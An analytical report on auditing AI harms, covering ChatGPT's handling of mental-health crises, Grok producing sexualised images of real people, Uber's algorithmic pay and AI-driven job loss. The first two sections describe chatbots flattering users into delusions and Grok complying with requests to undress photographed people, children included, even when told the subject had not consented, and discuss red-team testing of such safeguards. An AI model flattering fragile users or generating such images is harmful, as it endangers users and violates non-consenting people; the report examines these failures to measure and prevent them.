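OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially, because rare events are hard to measure. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that in 10 million messages, 1,000 really do. A detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest will also flag about 10,000 harmless messages:

900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%

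Only 8% of the detector's flags would be correct. OpenAI does not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how wrong the estimates might be. The detector may also miss people who hide their distress.

The estimates also do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused. Many people are suicidal for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they have nobody else to talk to. ChatGPT might worsen some crises and ease others. Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how those people would have fared without ChatGPT. Altman has said that serious problems affect a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

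### Tests with long and simulated conversations

OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts before changing its default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI tested the change on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Software graded whether the replies met the company's standards, and the company separately estimated how often replies to real users fell short.

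| Subject of conversation | Replies that met the standard, before and after | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in failures with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar crises | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% |

The test predicted the improvement with real users fairly well for suicide but overstated it in the other two areas. Some difference is expected because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. The two measurements are also not fully independent, because OpenAI wrote the standards for both. If those standards leave out a harmful kind of reply, neither column will reflect it.

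Clinicians found a more modest improvement over GPT-4o. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no undisputed standard for a test to apply.

OpenAI built another set of difficult examples from real situations to test long conversations, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say whether the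 team tested the version OpenAI had released that month. If it tested an earlier one, that might explain why its finding differs from OpenAI's estimate. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used conversations that mimicked mental health crises and also found a significant improvement, although GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audits the chatbot interfaces people use. This is sensible because an interface can behave differently from the underlying model. One Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing only the system prompt. A researcher testing the model through the API, without that prompt, might have seen no change.

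These tests are good at catching replies that nobody should receive and at comparing one version of a model with the next, but they don't measure how many people a model will harm. A simulated user can express a delusion for 100 messages, but it doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come back the next day in a worse state. Researchers would have to follow real users to learn whether fewer people end up in hospital when a model scores better.

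### Finding harm after release

Incident reports are often the first sign of a harm that nobody thought to test for. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. These emails served as informal incident reports, alerting the company to behaviour it had not seen before. Later reports from users and families led to the press investigations.

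Reports are a poor measure of how often harm occurs. A family may never see the conversations, and many people with delusions do not think anything is wrong. News coverage also prompts more people to come forward, so the number of reports can rise while the harm is falling. Drug regulators have the same problems with reports of side effects, and use the reports to decide what to investigate rather than to calculate risk. A report about a chatbot is far more useful if it includes the whole conversation, the date and the model version. Without the date, an investigator might have blamed Raine's death on an update that OpenAI had not yet released.

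California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, makes some reporting compulsory. It took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue.

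The law would expose a company that had no procedure, but the number of referrals is a weak measure of safety. A chatbot that fails to recognise distress will make few referrals, and the number will rise if the company improves its detection. OpenAI says ChatGPT prompted Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A state official reading the annual total would take those prompts as evidence that the safeguard worked and would not learn that he had died. A count of dangerous replies, checked by someone outside the company, would be more informative.

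Clinical studies measure what happens to people rather than what a chatbot writes. In late 2024 OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the voice mode made no difference, though some had feared it would make people more attached. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

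The study was also much too small to detect rare crises. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show them each week. If one version of a chatbot raised the rate by half, to 0.105%, researchers would need about 112,000 people in each of two randomly chosen groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

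No clinic could recruit 112,000 people, but that is only about 0.014% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. OpenAI already gives different versions to different users in its A/B tests. If it compared signs of distress as well as approval, it could learn whether a new version made crises more common. Lawsuits and simulated conversations can't establish this. Such a test would need a rule for stopping early because it could expose people to a harmful version. A/B tests that measure only approval carry the same risk, but they would not detect the harm.

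Outsiders would need to see the results, because OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer a version that keeps people talking. In October 2025, after users complained that the safer GPT-5 seemed cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

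## Sexual images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results on X. The images hurt people who had never used Grok, whereas GPT-4o's flattery put its own users at risk. Outsiders could measure the scale within days because the images were public. The yearly risk assessments and audits that EU law requires of X had contained no warning of the problem.

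### What X changed and what regulators did

X introduced a feature for editing real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could ask Grok to edit pictures that other people had posted of themselves, and it replied in public. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that victims ranged from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister.

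On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called it an insult that Grok would still do this "if you're willing to pay for it" (nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). On 14 January X added technical barriers to undressing people in images, but the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed this (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

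The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, after the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online, said Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site. Ofcom later narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and had not issued a provisional finding when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

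Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The illegal content duties in the UK's Online Safety Act cover AI images only when users share them with each other or come across them through a search. Ofcom can therefore examine how X spread the pictures, but probably not a picture that someone makes privately in the Grok app. The ICO, the data protection regulator, is investigating X and xAI, including whether they had safeguards against the misuse of personal data.

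The European Commission opened its own case in January, and it was still open in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The US government had intervened little by 19 January.

### Counting the images

Four counts of the images used different definitions and sampling methods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The non-profit AI Forensics published the first of the four counts, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports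 a single-day count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 of 4.6 million | 65% sexualised |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
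| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. It scaled both numbers up to the total:

(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone would put the second figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification mistakes could cause a larger error, because CCDH used AI to help sort the images and age is hard to judge from a picture. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, but AI Forensics did not limit its figure to sexualised images.

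CCDH's estimate of 3 million includes men and children and covers two more days than the estimate of 1.8 million. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million, which is much closer to the other estimate.

None of these figures is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether the people pictured had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and one woman may appear in hundreds of images.

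### A system that did what users asked

Grok mostly gave its users the pictures they wanted, whereas police software that matches the wrong face has made an error an auditor can count. xAI and X were at fault for what they allowed Grok to make and for how widely they spread the results, so an auditor needs a standard for which requests the system must refuse.

X put the responsibility on users. Its safety account warned in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Those users are to blame, but X gave anyone who could type a sentence the ability to make these images and an audience for them. Before Grok, people who faked nude photographs needed some skill with editing software and had to find an audience themselves.

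xAI had also made choices that raised the risk. In August 2025 it gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026). Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while outside estimates put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. A process audit could have found both the new mode and the small safety team before anyone used Grok to alter photographs.

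### What hostile tests can show

In a hostile test, often called red-teaming, the tester asks a system for things it should refuse. If the system complies even once, that proves its safeguard can fail. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented.

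The counts could not separate abusive images from harmless ones, because the same edited photograph can be harmless if the woman in it asked for it and abusive if a stranger did. Reuters avoided this problem by telling Grok that the subject had not consented. But real abusers have no reason to disclose this, so a system that refused only when told about the lack of consent would pass the test and still make abusive images for users who didn't mention it.

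A run of refusals is weaker evidence than a single failure. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, a tester who makes 300 requests has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no failures, so 300 refusals barely rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, 3 million such requests from users would produce 30,000 images.

The test cannot produce the 3 million figure because it doesn't measure how many people try to make these images. That number depends on whether the feature is free, how easy it is to find and whether others are using it. A tester with a paid account might have got the same results on 8 January and 10 January, even though X restricted the feature to paying users between those dates. A test also doesn't identify the people in the pictures or show what happened to them afterwards.

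Testers also have to cover every version of a product. The restrictions of 14 January could have worked perfectly on X while the separate app still digitally undressed people in images. In February and March 2026, Ofcom ran what it called a behavioural audit, in which its researchers examined X and Grok on X using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom (Ofcom, *Transparency notice*, 2026). Ofcom's October update on the investigation does not report the findings about Grok.

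### Tests that would be a crime

Testers can use photographs of consenting adults, but they have no similar option for sexual images of children, which are a crime to create in the UK and many other countries even when software generates them. A tester who requests such an image does not commit this offence if the system refuses, but if the safeguard fails, producing the evidence may be a crime. Developers therefore have a good reason to avoid the most important test.

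Some checks are still lawful. A developer can switch off the image generator and test only the filter that screens requests, or compare the training data with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The second check is relevant to Grok because a lawsuit accuses xAI of training it on such images. But neither check shows what the complete system would produce.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, could legally test whether a model can generate these images if ministers authorised them. The bill was still before Parliament in January 2026, when users were already making such images on X. The exception would protect testers only after the bill became law and ministers had authorised them. It would not protect journalists or academics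 without authorisation.

### X's risk assessments and audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes a broader approach than testing. Each year, an online platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. It must also reduce those risks, pay for an annual independent audit and publish the reports. In the UK, by contrast, a company only has to send its risk assessment to the regulator if asked, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*.

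Vergnolle found that X's first three reports did not assess Grok. In one of them, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

X could fairly reply that its third report covered the year to June 2025, which ended six months before the photo-editing feature appeared. But the DSA also requires a platform to assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on its risks before launching it. X (2025) wrote in the same report that all its products go through safety checks before deployment. The European Commission is investigating whether X carried out and submitted the required assessment for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). This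 assessment is probably the most useful thing an auditor could check, because X restricted the feature 16 days after its launch, far too soon for a yearly report to help.

X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the report treats the problem mostly as one of images made elsewhere.

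The audits did not correct the omission. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, criticised how the company assessed risks from its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed data risks separately but could not produce the assessment. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO. The Commission was already investigating X's handling of systemic risks, and BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, including those under which X should have assessed Grok.

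Albert reviewed all 19 audits from the first year and found that most auditors checked paperwork to see whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Only X received a negative opinion on the central duties to assess and reduce risks. Auditors withheld their opinions on four other platforms that the Commission was investigating. They said they did so because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

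KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, reports a steady improvement. Between the first and second years, the share of positive opinions across all DSA duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. The three shares add up to 100% each year, which suggests that KPMG left out opinions that auditors withheld. If so, the results can improve without any change at the platforms. For example, if 11 of 100 opinions were negative and auditors withheld five of those, six of the remaining 95, or about 6%, would be negative.

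Auditors can be tougher than this. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after rejecting the company's argument against checking every visitor's age. But even when a company reports a risk honestly, little may change. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns fraudulent advertisements, a risk that Meta had identified but that stayed largely unchanged through its first four yearly assessments.

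### Data access, takedown and criminal law

Independent researchers produced far better evidence about Grok than X's auditors did, but they relied on pictures that Grok posted publicly, so none of their counts includes images that people made privately in the separate app. The DSA gives researchers some rights to platform data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching those rights. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images. Marsh adds that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, so a study of Grok's account alone would miss part of it.

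Reports from victims can show who was hurt and how, which hostile tests and image counts cannot. But victims can only report images they know about. Someone whose photograph Grok altered in a public reply might see the image or hear about it from a friend, while someone whose photograph was altered in a private app might never find out.

A report can also trigger removal. UK law requires platforms to take illegal images down swiftly once they know of them, and the US Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, gives them 48 hours after a valid request. Removal can greatly help one person, but it works poorly at high volume. At CCDH's estimated rate, Grok made about 273,000 sexualised images a day. If X had removed each one 48 hours after it appeared, about 550,000 would have been online at any moment. Removal also doesn't delete copies that people have already saved.

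Criminal law can deter users from making these images. According to Ofcom, it has been an offence in the UK since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The police can prosecute only a small fraction of the people behind millions of requests, many of whom are abroad, so the offence works best alongside rules for the companies.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers must build in adequate technical safeguards. This requirement gives testers who try to make a system produce banned images a legal standard to test against.

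*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's wording, which covers "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so it may miss many of the pictures of adults in bikinis in the Grok scandal. Enforcement has barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

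## Pay set by algorithm: an audit from Uber drivers' own data

An Uber driver's pay offers appear only on that driver's phone, unlike the images that Grok posted on X, which anyone could count. Since 2023 Uber has set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip in the UK, and many drivers suspected that their share of the fare was shrinking. Researchers at the University of Oxford examined records that 258 drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. They found that hourly pay had fallen and waiting times had grown, but they could not show how much of this the new pricing had caused.

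### How Uber prices a trip

When Uber started in the UK, it charged passengers by distance and time and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when passengers paid more. In February 2023 Uber announced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer it was using it nationwide. Its software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, so either can change without the other. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the calculation uses the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

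The TUC, which represents British trade unions, argues that the software continually tests what rates workers will accept. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behaviour. This does not prove that Uber offers two drivers different pay for the same trip. An auditor would need both drivers' offers to test that, and the Oxford team did not attempt the comparison.

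### What one driver can see

Suppose a passenger pays £20 and the driver gets £15. Uber's share of the fare, or take rate, is:

(20 − 15) / 20 = 25%

A few weeks later another passenger pays £20 for a similar trip, and the driver gets £11:

(20 − 11) / 20 = 45%

The driver sees only the £15 and the £11, and can't tell from the lower offer whether Uber kept more or the passenger paid less. If the second passenger had paid £14.67, £11 would be the usual 75% of the fare. Some drivers used to ask passengers what they had paid, but Uber has banned this. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each fare.

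Even a driver who knew both fares could not infer a trend from two trips, because Uber's share varies so much from trip to trip. If the share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, comparing 10 trips from before a change with 10 from after it gives a difference with a standard error of 20 × √(2/10), or about 9 points, which would hide an increase of 4 points. With 1,000 trips in each period, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. A busy driver could collect that many, but would need records from many other drivers to tell whether they had lost as much, or whether the cause was a personal change such as working different hours.

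### Turning data requests into an audit

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the records from Uber on behalf of drivers who volunteered. It relied on the GDPR, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. Platforms often respond to such requests only after a complaint to a regulator or pressure from a lawyer.

A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 files. The files had no trip number linking payments to journeys, so the researchers matched the two by time. They also discussed the data with 15 drivers, who helped choose what to measure. The final dataset covers more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

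Most outside auditors have to rely on test accounts or screenshots, but these records came from Uber's own database. The researchers still depended on Uber to supply accurate data and had to work out what each field meant. In February 2022 the original-fare field stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and it became usable again only when dynamic pricing began. The team checked the fares with drivers and passengers but could not calculate Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing.

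### Pay, waiting time and Uber's share

Hourly pay depends on which hours are counted as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available to accept a trip. Uber pays them only from when they accept one. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay using both definitions, before deducting costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
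|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Fare money left after the driver's pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before February 2023 with the year after. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

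Hourly pay fell by 14% including waiting time but by only 3% excluding it. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on a trip or driving to a pick-up before the change, and about 53% afterwards. Longer waits therefore account for most of the fall. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers. More drivers competing for the same trips would have waited longer under the old pricing too.

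Uber responded to the study by saying that its take rate is stable, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds Uber Dynamic Pricing Cuts Drivers’ Pay Despite Higher Fares*. The average take rate supports this, but only because trips on which Uber kept very little or lost money offset those on which it kept more than half the fare. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

The mean also counts every trip equally, which understates Uber's share of total fares because Uber takes a larger share of higher fares. If Uber keeps 5% of an £8 fare and 45% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it has kept £18.40 of the £48 total, or 38%. The lead researcher, Reuben Binns, says in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) that drivers earn less per minute when the customer pays more.

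The money left for Uber rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 an hour. Particle.news also reports that fares per driver hour rose from £32.82 to £43.50. If those figures cover the same periods and hours, most of Uber's gain came from higher fares, and its share of fares rose only from about 26% to 27%. Some of the gain may also be general inflation, because the paper mentions no adjustment for it in this calculation.

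### Winners, losers and predictability

To see whether the change had affected drivers equally, the researchers followed 114 people who had worked throughout the year before and the year after. Average hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. The drivers whose pay held up or rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, but the difference was small and may not explain their better pay.

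Average pay for the 114 drivers fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The paper describes this drop as larger than the one among all drivers, which was 14%, so the two calculations probably treat inflation differently.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the team trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year from more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

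Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing had made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful, but their full results are less clear. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, which would be surprising if pay no longer followed the old patterns. The 2022 model may have failed partly because Uber changed its records that year. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips was again predicting well, scoring 0.89, so any disruption for drivers may have been temporary.

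### Volunteers and the question of cause

The 258 volunteers are a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. They were also younger, with 58% under 40 compared with 32% of London's licensed private hire drivers. People who sign up with a campaigning organisation may already have had problems with Uber. Following the same 114 people over time removes some of this bias, because each person's pay is compared with their own earlier pay. But drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to request their records.

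The university's announcement says that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings. The paper is more careful, and acknowledges that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. A better analysis would compare London with other cities during the months when London had the new system and they did not. But Uber has not published the dates on which each region switched, and most drivers in the study worked in London. Uber could easily make this comparison with its own records.

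### Dismissal by algorithm

Courts and regulators have made more progress on dismissals than on pay. A driver whose account stops working knows something has happened, even without knowing why.

Worker Info Exchange brought a case over automated decisions to dismiss Uber drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That October a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

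A much larger case began in 2020, when more than 170 French drivers complained to their data protection regulator (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million. The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings, all without human involvement. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

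Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people the practice affected. Data requests helped in this case too. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the French drivers seek information about decisions affecting their work.

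Italian authorities have focused on food delivery. The country's data protection regulator fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021 over its algorithmic management of riders, and a further €5 million in 2024. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for giving riders access to shifts. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that the system penalised riders who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The rule had the same effect on everyone who took part in a strike, though a rider who lost access to shifts afterwards might have suspected a fault in the app.

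The first large legal test of algorithmic pay is before the Amsterdam District Court. An international branch of Worker Info Exchange filed the claim in September 2026 for drivers in seven countries, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. The group argues that setting pay and allocating work by software are automated decisions with significant effects, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026). The claimants' network supplied the data for the Oxford study and now has a legal interest in its findings, so Uber's lawyers will probably question how the drivers entered the sample.

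### The EU Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a platform that controls how people work to treat them as employees unless it can prove that they are self-employed. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The rule could matter in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused in January 2026 to rule that all Uber drivers are employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026).

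The Directive also requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them, including how those systems judge performance. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can have a person review other significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state and must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

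These rights would help a driver whose account the software had blocked more than one whose pay was slowly falling, because a description of the pricing system does not show what drivers earn on average or how long they wait. Article 10 of the Directive may be more useful to the second driver, because it requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved. A platform evaluating itself could still report the most flattering measure, such as a mean take rate of 25%, so workers' representatives would need the trip records to check it. None of these provisions apply to the UK drivers in the Oxford study.

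*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline to implement the Directive. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December. Late countries risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

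## Labour displacement: what payroll data show and audits do not

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people used to do. An Uber driver can request trip records to check whether pay has fallen, but a graduate who isn't hired because employers now use AI for beginners' work has no record to request. The most detailed evidence comes from the payrolls of US companies. In June 2026, these companies employed 19% fewer people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI than they would have if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused.

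### How the same tool can cut jobs or add them

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat work as a set of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it. But the machine also lowers costs, so firms can charge less and sell more, and they need people for the tasks that remain. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the first two effects and concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

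Suppose a firm has L workers. A tool saves a share s of the labour that each order needs, orders grow by a share g, and the firm creates n jobs doing new tasks. It then needs:

workers = L × (1 − s) × (1 + g) + n

Two hypothetical translation agencies buy the same tool. Each employs 100 workers and translates 10,000 documents a year. One translates annual reports, which companies must publish whatever the price, so cheaper translation brings in little extra work. The other translates product pages for small online shops, many of which could not afford translation before.

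| | Annual reports | Online shops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before | 100 | 100 |
| Labour saved per document | 20% | 20% |
| Growth in orders | 5% | 50% |
| Workers needed for the old tasks | 84 | 120 |
| New jobs checking the tool's translations | 4 | 6 |
| Workers after | 88 | 126 |

Leaving the new jobs aside, an agency that needs 20% less labour per order needs more staff only if its orders grow by more than 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

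An auditor could give the tool a few hundred documents and measure which kinds it translates well, how many errors it makes and how much time it saves. The results would be the same for both agencies, so they could not show that one would shrink and the other would grow, because that depends on the customers. They also could not show who would lose work at the first agency. Its owner could dismiss 12 people, cut everyone's hours, stop using freelancers or hire no graduates for a year.

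### What the payroll records show

ADP runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It covers only their full-time workers under 70, who numbered between 3.5 and 5 million each month. The paper updates a version first published in August 2025.

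Their main measure of exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It counts in full if the model could do this alone, and half if the model would need extra software. In simplified form, for an occupation with t tasks, of which d need only the model and w need extra software:

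exposure = (d + 0.5w) / t

If six of an occupation's 20 tasks are of the first kind and eight are of the second, its score is (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.5. Software developers and receptionists score high, and cleaners score low.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore:

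1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations, employment across all ages grew by about 4%. The data therefore show no general loss of jobs to AI.

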